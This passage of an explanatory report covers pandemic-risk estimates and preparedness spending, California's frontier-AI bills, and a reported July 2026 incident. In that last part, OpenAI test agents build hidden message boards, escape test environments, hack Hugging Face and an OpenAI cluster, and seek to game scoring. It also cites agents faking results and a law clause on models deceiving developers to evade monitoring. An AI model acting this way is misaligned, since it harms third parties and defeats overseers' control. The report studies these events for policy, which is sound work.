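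The historical record gives some reason to doubt the 1.6% annual probability. At that rate, the world should have had about five severe influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2015, with only about a 4% chance of one or none, but the record shows one. The estimate may still be right for today, because people now travel more and live closer together, and because some earlier pandemics with unknown death tolls may have been severe. A simpler calculation, which assumes one pandemic every 315 years that kills between 1.1% and 2.7% of the population, gives a lower expected toll of 260,000 to 630,000 deaths a year at the 2015 world population.

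Fan and colleagues put the plausible range at 430,000 to 1 million deaths, and acknowledged that a separate group of modellers expected fewer. *Global health 2050* describes how that group has since used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. Simulation makes it easier to examine the assumptions one by one, but modellers still have to choose them.

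### Death counts from old plagues

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked further back for more extreme events, studying 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Their estimates imply that, among the deadliest epidemics, one with twice the death toll is only about 35% less likely.

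If that pattern continued without limit, the average toll would be infinite. But a disease cannot kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb transformed the data to cap the toll at 7.7 billion deaths. With this cap, the expected toll of an epidemic that kills more than about 200,000 people was 20.1 million, while the average for such epidemics in the historical record was 13.9 million. A planner who used the historical average would therefore understate the expected toll by almost a third.

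Cirillo and Taleb conclude that governments should not base precautions on average forecasts from epidemic models. They also object to comparing pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, which cannot multiply as infections do. Both warnings are fair, but they estimate how severe epidemics are, not how often they occur, so their results cannot determine how much to spend each year. Their estimate is also imprecise. They measure the fatness of the tail at 1.62, with a conventional 95% range from about 0.6 to 2.6. That range extends below 1, and the average would be infinite without a ceiling on deaths only if the true value is at least 1.

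In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated how often epidemics happen and how bad they are. They measured each epidemic's intensity by its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They used epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate how much rarer intense epidemics are than mild ones, and the number of epidemics of any size between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often new ones start today. Twenty years gives a usable count because mild epidemics are common, but the method assumes that the ratio of mild to intense ones has stayed the same.

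The estimated distribution of epidemic intensity has a very fat tail, in which doubling the intensity makes an epidemic only about 39% less likely. By the same estimates, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu would now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the time. One like COVID-19 would occur about once in 59 years, with a 95% range of 55 to 64 years.

That range was far too narrow. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Glennerster and colleagues used the corrected version and estimated a return period of 105 years for a pandemic like COVID-19. Their formula implies roughly 800 years for one like the 1918 flu. The original range allowed for errors in the historical death counts but not for mistakes in the rest of the analysis.

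Marani and colleagues varied each death count at random by up to 50%, and Cirillo and Taleb by up to 20%, and both still found fat tails. But random errors tend to cancel out, so these tests offer only limited reassurance about the death counts. If chroniclers exaggerated the worst plagues more than the others, or if many small outbreaks left no record, the tail would look fatter than it was, and random changes to the counts would not reveal the problem. The two studies also overlap after 1600, so they may share some of the same errors.

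Marani and colleagues wanted to study how diseases behave when nobody can treat them, so they estimated the tail without epidemics after 1945 or earlier ones that vaccines or effective treatment had ended. Applying their estimate to the present assumes that medicine has reduced the number of epidemics without making the worst ones a smaller share of the total. Antibiotics can now stop plague, so that assumption may exaggerate the danger. But Marani and colleagues also expect environmental change to bring people into contact with more animal diseases, and calculate that this could triple the chance of an extreme epidemic within decades.

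These studies give strong reasons to think that rare pandemics account for most of the expected loss, but their estimates differ too much to establish whether that loss is $300 billion or $1 trillion a year.

### What the money would buy

A government may not need to know the exact loss. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $31 billion a year, including at least $10 billion in new international funding. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented about 7% of an expected first-year loss of $427 billion. If pandemics were half as likely, it would have to prevent about 15%.

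Glennerster and colleagues analysed a programme in which governments would spend $60 billion on factories and supplies for making vaccines, then $5 billion a year to keep them ready. Manufacturers could then produce enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. The researchers estimated that the programme would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing, even allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

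That gain is only about 6% of the $8.4 trillion they expect the next major pandemic to cost, in today's terms. The programme is good value because it is cheap, but it would leave most of the loss in place. So a large gap between expected losses and spending is by itself weak evidence of neglect. Stronger evidence is that governments have passed up specific measures that seem to be worth many times their cost.

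Private companies are unlikely to invest in pandemic vaccine capacity on governments' behalf. COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40 a dose, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more vaccine course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. A company that built a factory decades early would bear the full cost but receive only a small part of the benefit.

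British officials put pandemic influenza at the top of their list of risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments pass up good investments in preparedness because they misjudge the odds. Floods and storms are a useful comparison because they happen often enough for officials to learn about them from experience. If governments underspend on preparing for those too, a lack of information about rare events cannot fully explain the underspending.

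### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records for 3,141 counties. Relief spending was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

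The analysis compared each county with itself in other elections, after removing swings that affected the whole country, so that a county that always votes for one party and always receives a lot of money would not distort the result. The president's party won more votes where it had spent more on relief. On average, spending on preparedness had no effect on votes.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages for American natural disasters, and the return on additional spending, or on pandemic preparedness, may differ. But the estimates show that a government can neglect preparedness even when the benefits arrive quickly.

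They suggested several reasons. Relief goes to particular people, who know they received it, while a flood wall protects everyone a little. The benefits of preparedness may come after the president has left office. Successful prevention is also hard to see, as with the swine flu programmes.

In large national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), most Americans favoured more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. They also said that they would reward candidates more for prevention than for relief. These findings challenge the conclusion of many political scientists that voters do not want preparedness. Support was strong before, during and after the worst of COVID-19, and it extended to public health disasters. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

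Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people cannot reward spending they have never heard about. A survey that describes a candidate's record on prevention gives respondents information that voters usually lack. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than about preparedness. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a briefing on that research, argues that legislators could win votes by correcting the mistake.

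If so, politicians may be misjudging their voters more than they misjudge the risk. But it is easy to support prevention in a survey, and in the ballot measures voters were deciding only on prevention. In a presidential election, prevention competes with the economy and every other issue. The surveys show that voters would probably tolerate more spending on preparedness, but not that they would demand it.

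### Waiting for another country to pay

Pandemics cross borders, so each country benefits when others prepare. Glennerster and colleagues point out that a country with its own vaccine factories buys less vaccine from abroad during a pandemic, which leaves more for countries that did not invest. Economists say a country is free-riding when it relies on such benefits without paying its share.

Suppose two countries can each build a vaccine programme for 6 units. If only one does, it gains 10 and the other gains 7. If both do, each gains 12.

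| | Country A's net gain | Country B's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Both build | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The countries' combined net gain is largest if both build. But once A has built, B's net gain is 7 if it waits and 6 if it builds, so it waits. Free-riding in this example leads to too little investment, but not to none, because A still gains by building alone.

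Estimates for real countries seem to follow the same pattern. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion more by investing alone than by waiting, and Brazil $15 billion more. The Development Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, notes that a country that invests alone gets first access to its own supply. Free-riding can therefore explain why the world invests less than it should, but it does little to justify a rich country investing almost nothing.

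The uneven distribution of harm makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues put the expected loss at 1.6% of national income in lower-middle-income countries and about 0.3% in rich ones. Because rich countries stand to lose the smallest share of their income, their governments could judge their own losses quite accurately and still neglect the global loss, even though they have the most money to spend.

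### After COVID-19

Governments created new funds and agreements in response to COVID-19, but there is little sign so far of a lasting rise in spending to the level these estimates would justify. The World Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund, which pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries, since 2022. The fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, while the estimated shortfall in international funding was at least $10 billion a year.

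Vaccine capacity was hard to maintain too. The Development Innovation Lab warned that companies might close valuable factories for mRNA vaccines, the first type to reach the public in 2020, because much of the world was tired of thinking about pandemics. In August 2025, the American health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the department would favour other types. Many vaccine researchers disagreed. The dispute was about how well mRNA vaccines work, so the decision does not show that the department thought a pandemic unlikely.

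International bodies also lost funding. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization, and it left a year later. In May 2025, the other members cut the organisation's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, although they also agreed to pay higher compulsory contributions. That budget covers far more than pandemics.

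At the same meeting, countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement after three years of negotiation. It would address free-riding by having manufacturers set aside part of their vaccine production for the World Health Organization to distribute during a pandemic. Before it could take effect, countries still had to agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, and then 60 countries had to ratify the agreement. The agreement does not set an amount that each country must spend on preparedness.

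Total spending is difficult to track because national budgets rarely separate pandemic preparedness from ordinary health care. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 fit the prediction from the laboratory experiments that spending rises after a memorable disaster and falls in quieter years. But the cuts also followed a change of government in the country that had been the largest donor, which alone could explain much of the fall.

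## California's AI safety bills and the standard of evidence

Estimates of pandemic losses rest on a thin historical record, but no comparable record existed for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence when California's legislature took up the subject in 2024. Lawmakers had to decide what other evidence could count and how much they needed to justify a rule. Of the four relevant bills they passed, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025, and signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026.

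### What SB 1047 would have required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, lists the "critical harms" that its sponsors wanted to prevent:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
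- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some models adapted from them. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom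 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable for imminent threats to public safety as well as actual harm.

An early version of the bill demanded more certainty than the final one. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it depended on whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. Testing can rarely do that. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can rule out only success rates above about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If 100,000 people later tried the same thing, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 successes. The final version required reasonable care, a standard that lets a developer weigh the chance of harm against the burden of preventing it. The change made the bill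 workable, but doubt about a model's abilities now counted less against releasing it.

Supporters of the bill argued that waiting was also risky. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly, in a statement published by the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill's author. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*.

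The legislature passed the bill by about three to one. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate.

### What the governor wanted to know

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how fast the models were improving and what they might soon be able to do.

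This is a lower standard than proof of harm, and it is reasonable for a risk without precedents. But Newsom did not explain what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill, so nobody could tell how far SB 1047 had fallen short. He also praised efforts to guard against "demonstrable risks", and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known dangers of AI in the previous 30 days. The evidence for a risk that has not yet caused any harm will nearly always look weaker than the evidence for those dangers.

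He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, so a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security. This is a much better argument for covering more models than for covering none. Another of his objections was that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. That test suits harms such as a biased lending decision or a hospital error, but it works poorly for extreme risks because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot.

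In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill would mainly have required developers who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. Newsom's own veto message called for safety protocols. Mowshowitz supported the bill, and his summary leaves out the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which were harder to accept.

### The expert report

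Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced he would work on the missing analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and others. Li had criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. She and two other academics led the group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

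The report accepted a broader range of evidence than many of the bill's opponents had, including predictions from modelling, simulation and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as well as harm that had already occurred. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon destroy a city to know that one could. The group did not endorse the most extreme forecasts about AI, but accepted that the consequences of inaction would be severe if those forecasts were right.

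Its historical comparisons included tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet. Tobacco and oil companies learned about the dangers of their products from their own research, long before the public understood them. The internet's designers made early security choices that later engineers found hard to undo. The group drew a fairly modest programme from such cases. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

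The comparisons are weaker support for early action than they appear. Tobacco was already killing people while the companies denied it, and historians remember these warnings because they proved correct. A group that had chosen the swine flu programme of 1976 would have drawn a different lesson. But even if AI does not turn out like tobacco, the case for disclosure requires only that companies know things about their models that the government does not, which is plainly true.

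### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

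| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
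| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |

The definition covers both an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a million, and a developer can describe either as a catastrophic risk without saying which it means. Like the 95th percentile in the old carbon estimates, the threshold does not reflect how bad the worst cases are.

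The law excludes some large losses. If criminals used a model to steal $2 billion through 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the loss would not count because it did not come from a single incident. The law also excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. That last exclusion, which SB 1047 also contained, limits the law to the danger that a model adds.

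New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, started with different thresholds. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That requirement matters more than the number of victims. A 1% chance of a disaster may well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call the disaster a probable consequence, so the rule could miss many extreme risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

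### What developers must disclose

Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it prevents theft of the model, and how it handles the risks of using the model internally. The developer must review the framework each year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent it involved outside evaluators.

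The state gets some information that the public does not. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, and they may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger.

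SB 53 leaves the most important decisions to the companies, which set their own danger thresholds and choose their own safeguards. They must then follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the published frameworks, which partly offsets this incentive.

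The rules on incidents have a bigger gap, because they count theft of a model or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

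A near miss is an event that did limited harm but could have done far more. Near misses are among the few sources of data about extreme risks, because they happen more often than the disasters themselves. If thieves copied a frontier model but nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident. This is an odd omission for a law intended to produce evidence, because near misses would provide much of the evidence available before a catastrophe.

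### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Legislators also considered requiring audits in SB 53. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that set the threshold at 100 people and required audits only from 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow. The final act has no audit requirement.

California legislators returned to AI safety in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit an AI system for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may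 not review their own work, and each report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor was given.

Neither act requires anyone to hire an auditor. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney said the bill established independent evaluations "to help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial". More importantly, the release also calls the framework voluntary.

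To encourage companies to take part, an early draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final act, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, since nobody yet knows how well auditors can detect the rarest and worst failures. But it also removed the main reason for a reluctant company to volunteer.

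### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts published in January 2025, calls the problem behind these bills the "evidence dilemma." Because AI can improve faster than researchers can study it, governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a danger arrives.

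Casper and colleagues, who are computer scientists, argue that a high bar for evidence makes the second mistake more likely. Their first reason is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and many have received money from the industry. An unprecedented failure leaves no evidence before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Taken alone, nine successes in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight.

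Their second reason is that the case for waiting depends on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and judged in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. California later enacted several of the others through SB 53.

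SB 1047 combined substantive and process rules. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases was substantive, while its requirements for protocols, test records and audits were mostly process. By this argument, the lack of good evidence that Newsom cited was a reason to oppose the ban but support the other requirements. SB 53 kept much of the process portion.

Suppose legislators think there is a 10% chance that frontier models are seriously dangerous. If they are, the harm will average 500 units a year, and a strict rule costing 100 units a year would prevent it. Legislators reject the strict rule because it would prevent an average of only 50 units of harm a year, which is less than it costs. A reporting rule costing 5 units a year, however, would soon reveal whether the danger is real. Legislators could then impose the strict rule only if it was needed, saving 400 units a year in one case out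 of ten, or 40 on average. The reporting rule is therefore worth having even though the strict one is not. But if the reports would reveal a real danger only a tenth of the time, the average saving falls to 4 units, which is less than the reporting rule costs. Because the value of a process rule depends on the information it collects, the gap in SB 53's incident reporting is more serious.

Casper and colleagues treat the cost of process rules as practically negligible. That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for yearly outside audits. They also compare Lofgren's letter with a doctor's 1965 testimony against tobacco regulation to show how similar the two sound. The resemblance is striking, but people have also demanded more evidence when they did need it.

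### The case for a higher bar

The sceptics make different arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, hold that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to check them against. They want policymakers to avoid acting on such estimates. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, thinks lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand what danger AI poses beyond that of other computer systems.

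A rule designed for a disaster that nobody has seen may guard against the wrong thing, as Britain's pandemic plans did. It can also take up the time of the few people who understand the technology, and fall hardest on models that happen to exceed an arbitrary threshold. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Casper and colleagues accept this, but think cost or computing may be the only practical measure until governments can evaluate models themselves.

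Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calibrate these probabilities, but refusing to regulate is also a decision made without knowing them. The problem with Casado's test is that the companies hold much of the information about added danger, so a legislature could wait indefinitely for it unless they had some duty to disclose it.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers including Li, is the most careful statement of the sceptical view. It asks for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it does not refute the article's argument. The two groups' views on policy are fairly close. Both could support most of SB 53, because requiring companies to publish a safety framework commits a state to little.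 Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, also worked with Casper on the international report. The harder disagreement is over rules like the release ban in SB 1047, and neither group's general principle is enough to settle it.

### Extreme risks came first

California's legislators appear to have taken extreme risks into account. SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with such risks, and it passed both houses easily. After the governor vetoed that bill, SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophe.

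Comparing the two bills also suggests why SB 1047 failed. SB 53 covers much the same unprecedented harms and uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had attacked in SB 1047, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. If the threshold or the coverage of unprecedented harms had been decisive in 2024, Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits, so the most likely explanation is that he objected mainly to the burden on developers.

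Another explanation is that the evidence had improved. In SB 53's findings, the legislature cites the expert report and recent advances in what models could do. Because the evidence and the bill both changed in the same year, it is impossible to tell from the public record which change persuaded Newsom.

Governor Newsom had an economic reason for caution, separate from any misjudgment of the odds. His veto message opens with the claim that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. If strict rules drove some of them away, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, while the whole world would benefit if the rules prevented a disaster. Countries have a similar incentive to let others build vaccine factories.

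These documents do not provide enough information to tell whether the veto gave the risk less weight than its expected loss warranted. Suppose the duties missing from SB 53 would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the duties would be worth their cost only if its annual chance were above 5%. If it would cost $1 trillion, the chance would only need to be above 0.05%. Newsom gave no figure for the probability, the loss or the cost of compliance.

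SB 53 will start to produce some evidence in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymous and will combine incidents from different companies. A summary with few incidents could mean that frontier models are safe, or only that the year's failures did not injure anyone.

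## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response of governments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking its own actions on a computer. California was due to start publishing summaries of AI incidents six months later. The attack did limited harm but could probably have done much more, so it is a test of whether near misses change how much weight officials give to extreme risks.

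### From a training run to another company's servers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs that began in May. In many of these runs, OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to contact one another. On 12 May one agent left a note for others on an internal server, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. But when heavy agent activity knocked out the server on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response did not know that agents were using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the message board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July agents had made a new board.

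Agents in the test had to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards used on its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. On 9 July one broke into an application on another cloud service, and on 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

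Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an intrusion into its systems by an unknown AI agent and had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company admitted its role two days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

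*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. The attack was pointless even for that purpose, because most of the agents already had the answers they needed and had misunderstood the scoring.

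The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of the warnings that came before the attack.

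METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Why an escape can look like safety

Researchers who study near misses usually focus on those in which only luck prevented a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

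In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The situation felt less dangerous to them, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Rounds without a loss had a similar effect in the repeated gambles described earlier.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. *Close encounters* (Dillon) calls the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one, and the same event can be either.

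A survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, suggests the opposite. Of the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, between 78% and 91%, depending on the hazard, reported a higher perception of risk. The survey cannot show that the close calls were the cause, since cautious people may be more likely to notice them. Neither the survey nor the experiments tested governments. Dillon says that researchers have yet to study what happens when members of a group interpret near misses differently.

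A harmless break-in can be a good reason to feel safer, but it can also raise the estimated risk, because it is evidence that break-ins are frequent. Suppose an official thinks the chance that a break-in causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. A harmless break-in lowers the official's confidence in the 1-in-10 figure from 50% to about 47%. Suppose the official also thought, before the break-in, that the annual chance of one was equally likely to be 5% or 90%. After seeing one within a year, the official should be about 95% confident in the 90% figure. Together, these changes raise the estimated annual chance of a catastrophe from 2.4% to 4.1%.

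If the official had already known that the annual chance of a break-in was 90%, the estimate would instead have fallen slightly, from 4.5% to 4.3%. A near miss is reassuring when the hazard is familiar, as when a hurricane weakens before landfall, but it should be alarming when few people thought the hazard could arise at all. For most officials, the July attack was probably closer to an unforeseen hazard, though less so for specialists who already knew about agents escaping their test environments.

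### Two readings of the July attack

Some facts support the resilient reading. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. OpenAI later found that its public chatbot's setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also had monitoring software that, in its current form, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. On this reading, OpenAI already had effective safeguards and only needed to use them.

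The same facts can also be evidence of vulnerability, because OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to the test. Its alert came eight days after agents entered Hugging Face. By then much of the activity had died down. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful clues and to many agents reaching the end of their runs, including all the coordinators the researchers had identified. Agents with a more destructive aim, or more time, might have done much more damage.

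Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. It missed them at least partly because the leaders who responded in early July did not know what another team had seen in May. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a similar problem at NASA, where two decades of records from unmanned flights showed that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's commitment to safety was weak.

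After the attack, OpenAI treated it as a sign of vulnerability. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

### What Washington did

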